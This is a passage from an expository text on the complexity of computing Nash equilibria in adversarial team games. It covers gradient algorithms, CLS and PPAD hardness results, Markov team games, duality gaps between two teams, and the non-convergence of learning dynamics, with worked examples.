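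## Can independent players reach a Nash equilibrium against a single adversary?

Computing a team's best independent strategies is NP-hard, so a team might settle for any Nash equilibrium, even one with a lower payoff than the TME. Teammates who each improve only their own play have no reason to leave such an equilibrium, because none of them can raise the team's payoff alone. The adversary is also already playing a best response, so the team's strategies guarantee at least the equilibrium payoff whatever the adversary does.

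Finding even one Nash equilibrium appears to be intractable in two-player games where the players' interests may be partly shared and partly opposed. For a team facing one adversary, the difficulty depends on the precision required. An *ε-approximate Nash equilibrium* is a strategy profile in which no player can gain more than ε by switching alone. A computer can find one in polynomial time if ε is moderate, but probably not if ε is extremely small.

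### Searches that always succeed

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so NP-hardness is the wrong measure of how hard it is to find one. Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou showed that a search problem that always has an easily checked solution can't be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which most researchers doubt. Complexity theorists instead classify such problems by the reason a solution must exist. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) describes the relevant classes.

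*PPAD* is the class of problems that can be reduced to finding the end of a path. The path runs through a finite set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. You are given a point that has an arrow out and none in. A path that starts there can never return to a point it has already visited, so it must end somewhere. The task is to find that end, or the start or end of any other path. The input is a short program that computes the arrows at any point you name, so with names 100 bits long there can be about 10³⁰ points. Finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary two-player game is PPAD-complete.

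*PLS* is the class of problems that ask for a local optimum. Every candidate has a score, and a short program gives another candidate to try. A candidate is a solution if the one the program gives has no better score. The score improves at every move, so the search can't revisit a candidate, but it may pass through exponentially many before it stops.

Constantinos Daskalakis and Papadimitriou introduced *CLS* (continuous local search) in 2011 to describe searches that improve a score by small moves through a continuous space. They conjectured that CLS was smaller than the overlap of PPAD and PLS. Fearnley and colleagues proved that the two are equal, and that CLS contains exactly the problems that gradient descent can solve on a bounded domain. Gradient descent lowers a function by taking repeated small steps in the steepest downhill direction. It ends at a *stationary point*, where no small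 step lowers the function by an amount proportional to the step's length.

As with NP-completeness, a polynomial-time algorithm for one CLS-complete problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for everything in CLS. CLS lies inside PPAD, so CLS-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than PPAD-completeness, but it is still substantial. Fearnley and colleagues point out that a polynomial-time algorithm for all of CLS could take one instance of a PPAD-complete problem and one of a PLS-complete problem and always solve at least one of them. Pavel Hubáček and Eylon Yogev also showed that CLS is hard under a cryptographic assumption about scrambling programs to hide how they work.

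### Small steps and a linear program

*Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* gives an algorithm for one adversary and any number of teammates. The teammates start from arbitrary strategies and repeat four steps:

1. The adversary finds the action that leaves the team with the least.
2. Each teammate works out what each of their own actions would earn against that reply, holding the other teammates' strategies fixed, and shifts a little probability towards the better actions.
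3. A linear program takes the teammates' new strategies and computes a mixture for the adversary.
4. If no player can gain more than ε by leaving the resulting profile, the algorithm stops.

Step 2 is a gradient step on the team's worst-case payoff. If the result isn't a valid probability distribution, the teammate uses the nearest valid one.

Step 3 is necessary because a best response alone is rarely an equilibrium strategy. The linear program that computes the adversary's half of a TME works from any stationary strategies, not only the best ones. The *Algorithms and Complexity* paper proves that approximately stationary strategies are enough, since their error grows only by a factor polynomial in the size of the game in the resulting profile.

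To show that the algorithm stops, the proof needs a score that rises at every step. The team's guarantee, g(x), is the obvious candidate, but it has sharp ridges where the adversary's best reply changes. In the matching game there is one wherever the teammates' probabilities of heads add up to 1. A step can cross a ridge and lower the guarantee, and the slope on either side of the ridge needn't shrink near the best point. The proof therefore uses a smoothed guarantee, a version of what mathematicians call the *Moreau envelope*:

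$$g_\ell(x)=\max_{x'}\;\bigl\{\,g(x')-\ell\,\lVert x-x'\rVert^2\,\bigr\}.$$

This is the best guarantee available near x, minus a penalty for distance from x. The constant ℓ limits how quickly the payoff's slope can change. If the best x′ is very close to x, then x is nearly stationary and the linear program gives an ε-approximate equilibrium.

While the algorithm is still running, the distance from x to x′ is at least of order ε. A step of size η then raises the smoothed guarantee by an amount proportional to η times the square of that distance, which is at least of order ηε². The step also introduces an error proportional to η², because the slope changes as x moves. To keep the error smaller than the gain, η has to be of order ε², so each step gains at least order ε⁴. Since payoffs are bounded, the algorithm stops within P/ε⁴ steps, where P is a polynomial in the size of the game, so halving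 ε multiplies this limit by 16.

Each step also has to be fast, but the full payoff table is too large to use when the team has many members. The paper therefore assumes that average payoffs can be computed without the table, which is possible for most kinds of game with a compact description. The running time then depends on the sum of the players' action counts, not their product.

The teammates don't need identical payoffs, as long as one common function gives each player's gain from switching strategy, as in a potential game. Suppose drivers choose routes while an adversary chooses how delays grow with traffic on each road, from a fixed list for that road. Each driver cares only about their own journey. If the adversary maximises the common function (the sum, over all roads, of the delays drivers would face if they joined the road one at a time), the algorithm finds an equilibrium as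 it would for a team. Its running time still depends on the number of routes, which can be exponential in the number of roads.

### Two runs on the matching game

Suppose both teammates in the matching game start by picking heads with probability 0.9 and use a step size of 0.1. The adversary picks tails, and the team scores 0.01. Against tails, a teammate earns nothing from heads and 0.1 from tails, because the other teammate picks tails one time in ten. Each teammate therefore raises the probability of tails from 0.1 to 0.105. That probability keeps growing by 5% a step, because each teammate's shift raises the other's payoff from tails.

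| Step | Each teammate's chance of heads | Team's guarantee | Largest gain from switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.010 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 0.837 | 0.027 | 0.110 |
| 20 | 0.735 | 0.070 | 0.125 |
| 30 | 0.568 | 0.187 | 0.059 |
| 33 | 0.4997 | 0.2497 | 0.0003 |

The last column assumes that the adversary plays the mixture from the linear program. At step 33 the team is almost at its TME value of 1/4. If ε were smaller still, the adversary would switch to heads, the next step would push the teammates back above 1/2, and they would keep moving back and forth around it. With smaller steps, they would stay closer to 1/2.

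Now suppose both teammates start at exactly 1. If the adversary picks tails, each teammate earns nothing from either action, so neither moves and the algorithm stops at the equilibrium with value 0.

Starting at exactly 1 is easy to avoid. Even from 0.999999, the same steps reach 1/2 after 269 rounds, provided ε is small enough. The tolerance ε is a bigger problem. If both teammates start at 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the most any player can gain by switching alone is 0.0098, so the algorithm stops at once. The team is then guaranteed only 0.0001, 1/2,500 of the TME value. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits only what each player can gain alone.

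In other games, the teammates can end up at a poor equilibrium even when they start some distance from it. Suppose the team scores 1 if both teammates pick heads, 1/2 if both pick tails and 0 otherwise, whatever the adversary does. If both start by picking heads with probability 0.3, each expects 0.35 from tails and only 0.3 from heads, so they move to tails and score half of what they could have. If they start at 0.4, they reach the better equilibrium.

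Restarting from many random points helps, as it does with iterated linear programming, but no polynomial number of restarts can reliably come close to the TME in every game, unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised algorithms. A team also can't easily tell whether it has missed another equilibrium. In *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) prove that, with two teammates, it is NP-hard to distinguish games whose approximate equilibria all lie close together from games with two that are far apart.

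### Why extreme precision is hard

A tolerance of ε = 10⁻³⁰ takes about thirty digits to write, but 1/ε⁴ is 10¹²⁰. By the usual standard, an efficient algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of digits, as linear programming does for two-player zero-sum games. For adversarial team games, finding an equilibrium at this precision is CLS-complete.

The problem belongs to PPAD because finding an approximate equilibrium in any finite game does. It belongs to PLS because the gradient algorithm is a local search that uses the smoothed guarantee as its score. The *Algorithms and Complexity* paper combines these results with the theorem that CLS is the intersection of the two classes to show that the problem is in CLS.

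To prove hardness, the paper relied on a result by Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein, who had proved CLS-hardness for large groups of players with identical payoffs and no opponent. Their proof can't cover small teams, because with two teammates and no opponent, the actions with the largest payoff in the table form an equilibrium, and a computer can easily look them up.

Anagnostides and colleagues showed in 2025 that adding an adversary makes finding a Nash equilibrium hard even with two teammates. Their proof starts from a game in which two players have the same actions and a shared payoff, and swapping their choices doesn't change that payoff. Finding an equilibrium of this game is easy, but finding a *symmetric* one, in which both players use the same probabilities, is CLS-complete. For example, if the players score 1 only when they choose different sides of a coin, it is an equilibrium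 for one to choose heads and the other tails, but the only symmetric equilibrium is for both to flip fair coins.

In the proof, the adversary forces the two players to use similar strategies. If they have n actions each, the adversary has 2n+1. One gives the adversary a fixed payoff. Each of the others corresponds to one player and one of that player's actions. Its payoff is the probability that this player picks the action minus the probability that the other player does, multiplied by a large factor of order 1/ε.

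Suppose the first player picks some action noticeably more often than the second. The adversary can then earn more from a bet than from the fixed payment. But the first player can make every bet worthless by copying the second player's probabilities, so this isn't an equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues also show that the adversary must choose the fixed payment almost all the time, because if it placed any bet often, a player would shift probability to make that bet lose. The two players are then playing very nearly the original game, and playing it symmetrically. An algorithm that found equilibria of the three-player game to high precision would therefore find symmetric equilibria of the original.

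The problem stays hard even when the payoff is a sum of terms that each involve only two players, as in this construction. When the other side is also a team, the problem becomes hard at lower precision too. In 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that with two independent players on each side, finding a Nash equilibrium to even moderate precision is PPAD-complete.

The TME can require irrational probabilities, and in some games so does every other Nash equilibrium, so a computer cannot write any of them down exactly as fractions. The 2025 paper gives an example with two teammates and an adversary, who have two actions each, and rational payoffs. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, one teammate chooses an action with probability (9√3−11)/600, or about 0.8%. The *Algorithms and Complexity* paper conjectures that finding exact equilibria is complete for FIXP, a class of problems about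 exact fixed points.

### Games with changing states

In many contests, each choice affects the situation in which the players make the next one. Two patrol boats chasing a smuggler, for example, change their positions with every move. Lloyd Shapley introduced a model of such contests, the *Markov game*, in 1953. In each round, all players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. The state and the actions determine the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. Play continues indefinitely, and a discount factor γ makes each round count γ times as much as the one before.

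Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022) put a team and a single adversary into this model in *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*. A player's strategy, or *policy*, gives a probability for each action in each state. Teammates randomise independently but have no private information, so what makes the satisfiability game hard doesn't arise. Like team games with a single move, the model includes two-player zero-sum games and games of pure cooperation as special cases.

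Their algorithm, IPGMax, keeps the structure of the one-move version. In each round, every teammate takes a gradient step on their own policy, and the adversary replies with a best response. Finding this response is a standard problem because, with the team's policies fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary decision problem with changing states. After the last round, the algorithm picks one of the team's intermediate policies and computes the adversary's policy with a linear program.

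The hard part was justifying the linear program. In a one-move game, the average payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, but in a Markov game, a teammate who changes policy also changes how often play reaches each state. The payoff is then no longer linear, and the usual duality argument fails. Kalogiannis and colleagues instead write the team's problem as a non-linear program and prove that it has *Lagrange multipliers*, which measure how much each constraint matters at the optimum. Some of these multipliers correspond to how often the adversary should take each action in each state, and the linear program recovers a policy for the adversary from them.

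If a player's teammates keep their policies fixed and no small change to the player's own policy helps, no large change helps either. This property, called *gradient domination*, holds for each teammate separately but not for the team as a whole, so the algorithm finds an equilibrium but not necessarily the best one.

The proof has two important assumptions:

- Play can begin in any state with positive probability. Without this, the gradient might say nothing about states that play rarely reaches, and a player could keep a bad policy there.
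- The algorithm knows the payoffs and the transition probabilities, which it needs for the linear program.

IPGMax runs in time polynomial in the number of states, the sum of the players' action counts, 1/(1−γ) and 1/ε. The polynomial is enormous. With S states, A actions in total across all the players, and a number D that measures how much more often play can visit a state than start there, the algorithm calls for

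$$T=\frac{512\,S^8D^4A^4}{\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^{12}}$$

rounds. Take two states, two teammates and an adversary with two actions each, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and D = 1, its smallest possible value. Total payoffs then lie between 0 and 10, so ε is 1% of the range, and T is about 1.7×10²⁴. A computer that completed a billion rounds per second would need more than 50 million years. The formula covers the worst case, and a program that checked its progress could stop much earlier. It does mean that the theorem alone gives no assurance for a practical run, even on a toy game.

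The theorem also guarantees only that at least one round produces a good policy, and that round may not be the last. Kalogiannis and colleagues handle this by picking rounds at random. The chance that none of them has a good policy shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds picked.

### Learning from play alone

Real players often don't know the rules for how the state changes. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) gave the first algorithm that reaches an approximate equilibrium from samples of play. Each player observes the state and their own reward, but not the other players' actions.

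The linear program requires the full model, so the 2024 algorithm, ISPNG, avoids it by adding a small penalty when the adversary concentrates on a few actions. The penalty is ν/2 times the sum of the squared frequencies with which the adversary takes each action in each state, where ν is a small positive number and later rounds count for less. The adversary's payoff is linear in these frequencies, though not in its policy, so subtracting the penalty leaves exactly one best reply, which changes continuously with the team's policies.

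In a single round of the matching game with ν = 0.1, the adversary always picks tails if each teammate picks heads with probability 0.55 or more, and always picks heads if each does so with probability 0.45 or less. Between these thresholds, the adversary's probability of picking tails rises gradually from 0 to 1. If each teammate picks heads with probability 0.5, the adversary's best reply is to do the same. That reply is already its equilibrium strategy, so no linear program is needed to compute it.

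The adversary and the team learn in turns. While the teammates hold their policies fixed, the adversary plays repeatedly and learns an approximate best reply in the penalised game. The teammates then all play against that reply. Each estimates its gradient from the results and takes one small step, raising the probability of actions that tended to precede high rewards. Then the adversary starts again. Every player keeps a small minimum probability on each action so that it continues to gather information about all of them.

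The penalty also affects the gradient that the teammates should follow, but they can't compute its effect because they never see the adversary's actions. Their gradient estimates are therefore slightly wrong even with unlimited data. A smaller ν reduces this error but makes the adversary's reply change more abruptly, so the proof has to balance the two. Even then, the gradient can change in proportion to the square root of a change in the team's policies. This is too fast for the standard convergence theorems, so the paper proves a new one.

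The numbers of rounds and samples are polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε, and again depend on the sum of the action counts. With ten teammates and ten actions each, the sum is 100, whereas a single player choosing for all of them would have ten billion joint actions in every state. The bound also grows with D and with the inverse of the smallest starting probability of any state, so a game that almost never starts in some state may need far more samples.

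The teammates learn without exchanging messages, but the algorithm is guaranteed to work only if the adversary waits for them to finish each step, learns the reply to a penalised game, and then stops adapting while they take the next step. An adversary trying to win would have no reason to do this, so the algorithm is better suited to computing strategies in simulation, where one programmer controls every player, than to learning them during a real contest. It also stores a separate probability for every action in every state, so it can't handle games with too many states to list. Researchers use neural networks for those games.

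In 2022, Kalogiannis and colleagues suggested that the two sides might learn at the same time if the adversary adapted faster than the team, and the 2024 paper still lists this as an open question. Earlier work had shown that some standard learning rules fail to converge to an equilibrium in team games, even when each player has only two actions. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) names adversarial team games as one of the few classes of Markov game, where the state can change, for which anyone has proved any kind of convergence. The others it names are two-player zero-sum games and Markov potential games.

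## What changes when both sides are teams?

Against a single adversary, a team's best independent strategies always belong to some Nash equilibrium, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium if the precision is moderate. But when the adversary is a team whose members also randomise independently, either side's best committed strategies may not belong to any equilibrium. Finding even one equilibrium is then as hard as in games where every player has their own interests.

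### Who has to commit first

Schulman and Vazirani illustrate the problem with a game between two-player teams A and B. Each player picks heads or tails, and a team "agrees" if both its members pick the same side. If both teams agree, Team A wins when the sides match and Team B wins when they differ. If only one team agrees, it wins, and if neither does, the game is a tie. The table gives Team B's payoff.

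| | B: both heads | B: both tails | B: split |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: both heads** | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **A: both tails** | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **A: split** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose Team A commits first, its members choosing heads with probabilities p and q, and Team B replies knowing p and q. If both members of Team B pick heads, they lose only when both opponents pick heads, so they average 1−2pq. If both pick tails, they average 1−2(1−p)(1−q). As in the matching game, the smaller of pq and (1−p)(1−q) is at most 1/4, so Team B can always get at least 1/2. Team A can hold it to exactly 1/2 if each member flips a fair coin. If Team B commits first, the same calculation with the roles exchanged gives Team B −1/2, so the team that commits last gains 1/2 in either case.

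The *duality gap* is Team B's payoff when Team A commits first minus its payoff when it commits first, divided by the largest absolute payoff in the table. The gap is never negative, and here it is 1. In a two-player zero-sum game it is always 0, by the minimax theorem.

If each team could draw a joint action in secret, the game would be worth 0 in either order. A team's *defensive gap* is the amount it loses when it must commit to independent strategies instead of a correlated one. Each team loses 1/2 here. The two defensive gaps always add up to the duality gap, because both are measured from the value of the coordinated game. A single player has a defensive gap of 0, so in the matching game the team's defensive gap equals the whole duality gap of 1/4. The defensive gap measures the same loss as the price of uncorrelation, but as a difference instead of a ratio.

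Nash equilibria also become less informative. In Schulman and Vazirani's game, all four players flipping fair coins is an equilibrium with an expected payoff of 0. Team A playing heads and Team B playing tails is also an equilibrium, because neither member of Team A can produce a match alone, and Team B gets 1. All four playing heads is another, and Team B gets −1. Against a single adversary, no equilibrium gives a team more than it can guarantee, but here Team B can guarantee only −1/2 and gets 1 in one of the equilibria.

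In this game, the coins that the teams would commit to happen to form an equilibrium. Commitment strategies don't always do so, even in the matching game that pays 2 for tails. There, an adversary who has to commit first does best to pick heads with probability 2/3, which limits the teammates to an expected payoff of 2/3 even if they coordinate. If each teammate then plays a best response to the other two players, they both pick heads, both pick tails or both flip fair coins. In all three cases the adversary would do better by always picking one side, so its strategy is not part of any Nash equilibrium. The theorem of von Stengel and Koller applies only to the team's strategy.

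We can turn this into a game between two teams by giving the adversary a partner whose choice makes no difference, having the teams play a second copy at the same time with the roles exchanged, and adding up the payoffs. In the combined game, neither team's best committed strategies belong to any equilibrium.

### How large the gap can get

With k players on each side, two actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, Schulman and Vazirani prove that the largest possible duality gap is

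$$2\,(1-2^{\,1-k}).$$

This is 0 for one player a side, 1 for two, 1.5 for three and about 1.996 for ten. The payoff range is only 2, so in the game above with ten players a side, where a team agrees only if all its members do, whichever team commits first is almost certain to lose.

The proof that no game does worse converts a correlated strategy into independent ones. If a player on a team of k players takes their rarer action with probability x under the correlated strategy, they now take it independently with probability (2x)^(1/k)/2. For example, if two teammates each took an action in 2% of games under the correlated strategy, each now takes it in 10%, and both take it together in 1%.

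In general, each joint action keeps at least 2^(1−k) of its original probability, and the rest of the time the payoff is at worst −1. If v is the value of the coordinated game, Team B therefore loses at most (1+v)(1−2^(1−k)) by playing independently. The same argument limits Team A's loss to (1−v)(1−2^(1−k)), so the two losses add up to at most 2(1−2^(1−k)), whatever the value of v. Basilico and colleagues reach the same factor with a procedure that lets one teammate keep the original frequencies, whereas here all the teammates follow the same rule.

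With m actions per player, the same method gives an upper bound of 2(1−m^(1−k)). The game with two winning joint actions falls well short of this bound, because a team can ignore its other actions and split its probability between those two. Schulman and Vazirani therefore use a larger, randomly chosen set of special joint actions, whose size doesn't depend on k. They prove that when k is large, a team whose players randomize independently can give only a few of these joint actions a probability much above m^(−k), which is roughly what uniform play gives each of them.

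The special joint actions form a *tournament*, in which one action in every pair beats the other. Rock, paper, scissors is a tournament in which every action loses to some other action. Paul Erdős proved in 1963 that in some larger tournaments, for any small set of actions, a single action beats all of them. The team that commits last can therefore pick a special joint action that beats the few its opponents play with noticeable probability. It wins unless the opponents play one of the other special joint actions, which becomes very unlikely as k grows. The duality gap then approaches 2 almost as fast as the upper bound allows.

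Schulman and Vazirani also consider games in which individual players, rather than whole teams, commit one after another. In the two-action game, Team B can get at least 1/2 for any team size if two members of Team A commit before anyone on Team B, regardless of the order of the remaining players. In other games, the advantage of committing later builds up gradually. The duality gap stays well above 0 as the team size k grows, but swapping two neighbours in the order changes the value only by an amount proportional to 1/k.

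In their biological example, the defensive gap is what a species loses through the independence of its genes. For firms, it is a simple measure of an old idea in economics, that the difficulty of coordinating people limits how large a firm can grow. The theorem describes worst cases, though, and the games that reach them are highly structured. Schulman and Vazirani leave open which natural conditions keep the gap small.

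### Why gradient methods move away from equilibrium

Players who can't work out an equilibrium might still learn one by adjusting their strategies as they play. Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2023), in *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games*, tested this idea on four standard methods:

- In *gradient descent-ascent*, all players shift probability at the same time towards the actions that currently pay them more.
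- *Optimistic gradient descent-ascent* also extrapolates from the previous step, to anticipate what the opponents will do next.
- The *extra-gradient method* takes a trial step and then moves according to the payoffs it finds there.
- *Optimistic multiplicative weights* extrapolates too, but multiplies probabilities by a factor instead of adding to them.

Their main example changes one number in Schulman and Vazirani's game. A team whose players agree while their opponents don't now wins ω, a number between 0 and 1. This removes the equilibria without randomness and leaves only one Nash equilibrium, in which each of the four players flips a fair coin.

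A short calculation explains what goes wrong. Let a₁ and a₂ be the amounts by which Team A's probabilities of heads exceed 1/2, and b₁ and b₂ the same for Team B. Team A's average payoff is then

$$(a_1+a_2)(b_1+b_2)+2\omega\,(a_1a_2-b_1b_2).$$

The first term is ordinary matching pennies. Team A gains by leaning the same way as Team B, and Team B gains by leaning the other way, so the two teams circle the equilibrium. The second term rewards teammates for leaning the same way as each other, so when one leans slightly towards heads, the other gains by doing the same, and the whole team moves further from 1/2. Together, the two effects produce an outward spiral. With ω = 1/2 and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent-ascent multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about 1.12 at every step, so a small error grows tenfold in about 21 steps.

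The other three methods can damp the circling in two-player games, but with small steps the damping is too weak to help here. It is proportional to the square of the step size, while the outward push is proportional to the step size itself. Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that for small enough steps, all four methods have zero probability of converging from a random starting point.

In two-player zero-sum games, players who use such methods can often still reach an equilibrium by averaging their strategies over time. In experiments on a variant of the game with different payoffs, the averages converged to points that were not equilibria.

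The proposed remedy comes from control theory, where engineers use similar feedback to stabilise a system without knowing its resting point in advance. Each player keeps a running estimate of where their strategy will settle. Each update combines the usual gradient step with a move part of the way towards the estimate, which itself slowly follows the strategy. In the game with ω = 1/2, the constant that sets the strength of this pull must lie between 1 and 5. A weaker pull can't stop the spiral, and a stronger one makes the estimate itself drift away.

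This method converges to an equilibrium only if the players start close enough to it. A more general version can stabilise nearly any equilibrium, but Kalogiannis and colleagues point out that choosing its settings may require knowing the equilibrium first. The simple version relies on a condition that also depends on the payoffs near the equilibrium, so players can't easily check in advance whether it will work.

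Standard methods can work in some two-team games. Kalogiannis and colleagues also trained a small generative adversarial network, in which two generators imitate samples from a mixture of two bell curves and two discriminators try to tell the imitations from real samples. Gradient descent-ascent failed to learn the mixture, but optimistic gradient descent-ascent, the extra-gradient method and their own method succeeded.

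### Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete

For one adversary, the gradient algorithm with a linear program finds an ε-approximate equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴. In June 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that with two teams of two players, finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when ε is *inverse polynomial*, meaning that 1/ε grows only polynomially with the size of the game. No algorithm for two teams can therefore run in time polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game, unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. Finding an equilibrium between two teams of independent players is thus as hard as finding one among many players with separate interests.

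The result also holds for *polymatrix* team games, in which the payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on two players. In 2011, Yang Cai and Daskalakis proved such games PPAD-hard for three teams and left the two-team case open.

The proof builds on *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) and combines two problems that always have a solution but are PPAD-hard to solve.

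- *PureCircuit* is a circuit, possibly with loops, in which every node needs the value 0, 1 or "undecided". A NOR gate must give 1 if both its inputs are 0, and 0 if either is 1. A PURIFY gate copies a definite input to two outputs, and if the input is undecided, at least one output must still be definite.
- *LinVI* supplies a matrix D and a vector c. The task is to find a point z, with all coordinates between 0 and 1, at which (Dz+c)ᵢ(z′ᵢ−zᵢ) is at least −ρ for every coordinate i and every alternative value z′ᵢ, where ρ is a small tolerance.

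Every approximate equilibrium of the constructed game contains a solution to at least one of the puzzles. For each circuit node, one team controls a group of numbers x and the other controls a group y. The node's value is 0 if x and y are close together and 1 if they are far apart. When a gate switches a node on, it activates a payoff term taken from LinVI, one of the puzzles. If x and y stay close together at an approximate equilibrium, their common position solves LinVI. Otherwise, they are far apart and the node correctly has the value 1. When the gate switches the node off, the players bring x and y together.

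The gates that read a node also disturb it, because their payoffs depend on the same distance. The proof therefore makes a huge number of copies of each node and adds a different offsetting term to the payoff for each copy. In some copies, this term nearly cancels the disturbance, and the argument works for those copies.

Three further steps turn this construction into a game between two pairs. A player's payoff is linear in their own probabilities, so a squared distance can't appear in it directly. Instead, the proof represents each number twice and lets the opponents bet on any difference between the two versions. The proof for a single adversary uses the same device to force two teammates to play alike.

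Some payoff terms also multiply the variables of three players on the same team, which would require at least three players per team. Anagnostides and colleagues write each product as a combination of cubes, such as t³, and replace each cube with a family of its tangent lines. An extra variable, which one of the teams controls, selects the tangent that fits best at the current t, so only products of two variables remain.

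Finally, each of the four players takes over a large group of the remaining variables. In each action, a player picks one group of options and a choice within it, and a side game keeps the players from putting too much probability on any single group.

"Inverse polynomial" precision can be very fine. The first stage of the proof requires ε below n^(−39), where n is the number of coordinates in the LinVI puzzle, so with ten coordinates ε must be below 10^(−39). The proof establishes how the difficulty grows in theory, but it is not evidence that a tolerance of 1% is hard to reach in a game of practical size.

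Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2016 that, under a plausible assumption, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in general games requires quasi-polynomial time even when the error ε is a small constant. Whether this result extends to team games with a constant number of players is open, and Anagnostides and colleagues call it an important question.

### What the result means for optimisation

A two-team game is a special case of *min-max optimisation*, in which one side chooses x to make a function f(x, y) small and the other chooses y to make it large. The usual goal is to find an approximate *stationary point*, where neither side can gain much by a small move. For the payoff function of a team game, these points correspond to approximate Nash equilibria.

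Minimising a single smooth function is far easier, because gradient descent finds an approximate stationary point in time polynomial in 1/ε. In 2021, Daskalakis and two colleagues proved that min-max optimisation is PPAD-hard when one side's choice restricts the other's options. Bernasconi and Castiglioni extended the hardness to the more common case where each side has its own separate set of options, but their proof used a complicated function. The team-game result implies that the problem is PPAD-complete even for quadratic polynomials in which no variable is squared.

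Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) independently reached the same conclusion in the same month in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*. They start from the same two puzzles but build the gates by giving payoff terms sharply decreasing weights, so that the heavier terms fix their variables before the lighter ones can interfere. In their hardest examples, each variable appears in at most three products. They also derive hardness for team games with many players who have two actions each, and for team games with two players a side who have many actions.

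Quadratic polynomials are the simplest hard case, because the problem is easy when f is linear. Bernasconi and colleagues also note that a quadratic min-max problem with rational coefficients always has a stationary point with rational coordinates, while some cubic problems have only irrational ones. A reduction from cubic to quadratic problems therefore can't preserve exact solutions, so both groups had to work with approximations.

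Two other papers concern more general functions. In *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026), *Bernasconi* and three colleagues prove a lower bound for algorithms that can only evaluate the function and its slope at chosen points. The bound doesn't depend on any complexity assumption. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves that the problem is CLS-hard even when each side controls a single number between 0 and 1. By contrast, a finite game with one player per side and two actions each is a two-by-two table that can be solved by hand.

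The hardness results also bear on why learning methods fail. In 2025, Anagnostides and colleagues studied games that look the same from both sides. If both teams start from the same strategies and follow the same algorithm, they stay identical, so any equilibrium they reach must be *symmetric*, meaning both teams play the same way. Finding a symmetric equilibrium is PPAD-complete with three players on each team, even at inverse-polynomial precision. So unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time, no such pair of learners can always converge quickly.

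Anagnostides and colleagues present their 2026 theorem as an explanation for the failures that Kalogiannis and colleagues found. The theorem explains why no fast method can work in every two-team game. The outward spiral, not the theorem, explains why four methods fail on a game with four players and two actions each, where every player chooses each action with probability 1/2 at equilibrium.

### Several adversaries who act separately

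Much of the difficulty disappears if the adversaries do not affect one another. *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan, 2025) studies polymatrix games in which teammates may share payoff terms and each teammate plays a zero-sum game against each adversary, but no payoff term involves two adversaries. It proves that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is CLS-complete when ε is exponentially small, even if every player has only two actions, which is the same level of difficulty as with a single adversary.

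Maddila and colleagues drop the requirement that payoffs be sums over pairs. In their model, each adversary's payoff may depend on its own action and the actions of the whole team, but not on the other adversaries' actions. The team's payoff is minus the sum of the adversaries' payoffs. The games of Hollender and colleagues fit this model, because any term that involves only teammates can be added to one adversary's payoff without changing that adversary's incentives.

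| Opponents | Inverse-polynomial ε | Exponentially small ε |
|---|---|---|
| One adversary | polynomial time | CLS-complete |
| Several independent adversaries | polynomial time | CLS-complete for polymatrix games |
| A second team | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

Maddila and colleagues obtain the polynomial time in the middle row by extending the one-adversary algorithm. Each adversary now finds their own best response and gets their own mixture from the linear program, and the limit on rounds is still proportional to 1/ε⁴.

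The proof merges the adversaries into one imaginary player who picks an action for each of them and receives the sum of their payoffs. Ten adversaries with ten actions each become one player with ten billion actions, so running the old algorithm on the merged game would be impractical. But each term of the sum depends on only one adversary's action, so all that matters is how often each adversary takes each action. In this example, the linear program needs 100 probabilities and one extra number for each teammate. If the merged player's strategy is part of an equilibrium, those frequencies give equilibrium strategies for the separate adversaries.

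In one example, two defenders guard two locations against two adversaries. An adversary who goes to a location gets its full value if no defender is there, half if one is, and nothing if both are. The first adversary values the locations at 0.8 and 0.2, and the second at 0.4 and 0.6. In equilibrium, each defender and the first adversary independently pick the first location with probability 0.8, and the second adversary always goes to the second location. The adversaries' average rewards are 0.16 and 0.48. They would gain nothing by planning together, because neither one's reward depends on where the other goes.

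When the adversaries have a reason to agree, as in the game with four coins, the payoff depends on how often they make the same choice, and their separate frequencies no longer determine it. A merged player could choose the same side for both in every game, while two separate players who each flip a fair coin agree only half the time.

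## How can a coordinated strategy be built one plan at a time?

Teammates who secretly draw a joint plan at random avoid the problems of order and poor equilibria, but the linear program for their best strategy, the TMECor, is usually too large to write down.

Celli and Gatti set this program up in a mixed form. The adversary, who never forgets anything, uses the compact sequence form, while the team chooses a probability for every joint plan. One constraint for each of the adversary's sequences of actions ensures that the team's guaranteed payoff holds however the adversary plays. In Kuhn poker with three players and 12 cards, two teammates have 96 information sets between them and two actions at each, so there are 2⁹⁶ joint plans, or about 8×10²⁸. The adversary has only 97 sequences, so the payoff table has 97 rows and one column for each joint plan. Merging plans that always lead to the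 same endings reduces the number of columns, but still leaves far too many to list.

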